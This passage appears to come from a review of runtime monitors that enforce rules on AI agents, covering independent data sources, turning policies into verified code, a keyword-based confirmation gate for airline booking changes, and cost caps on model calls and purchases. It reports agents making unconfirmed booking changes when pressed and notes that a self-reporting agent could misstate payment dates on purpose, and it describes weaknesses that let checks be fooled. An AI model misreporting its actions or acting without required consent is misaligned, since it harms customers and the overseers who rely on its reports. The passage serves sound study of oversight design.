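The monitor must also get its information from a source other than the agent. If an assistant supplies the dates of its own payments, it could count one against tomorrow's budget, by mistake or on purpose. Amounts should likewise come from the bank's records, not the assistant's description. Even an outside source can be incomplete. Khan's limit assumes that model providers report their charges accurately, but they may omit the final usage figure when someone cancels a response partway through.

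Someone also has to translate the rule into code correctly, because the proof covers only the code. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, language models preserved the meaning of written requirements in only 25% to 34% of cases when translating them into a formal planning language. Kamath and colleagues had more success when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules for Agent-C. A small model did exactly as well on the retail tasks with these rules as with the researchers' hand-written ones, but this result covers only one policy and one model.

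Sikaroudi's work shows how a rule can lose part of its meaning when it is turned into an automatic check. An airline's policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. Sikaroudi's gate gives the agent the tools for changing bookings only if the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah". When simulated customers told the agent to stop asking and just do it, an ordinary agent using Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs. The agent with the gate made none. It completed 105 tasks, compared with 112 for the ordinary agent, a difference that could be due to chance. But the gate can't guarantee that the customer agreed, because it checks only for the word and would also open for "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button instead.

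Finally, the monitor needs an upper limit on an action's cost before allowing it. This is hardest for model calls. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, so a budget could look exhausted while much of it was unspent. In a trial with a cap of $0.05, the method refused 18 of 40 tasks even though the final bill was $0.0404. Counting tokens with the provider's own tool makes the estimate nearly exact but adds 1 to 2 seconds per call. For reasoning models, Khan's method doesn't guarantee the cap, because providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on output length doesn't cover.

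For a purchase, the monitor can reserve the full price, including tax and any currency conversion. If the supplier can't give a final price, the monitor can reserve a maximum, but the cap then holds only if the bank rejects any charge above that maximum.
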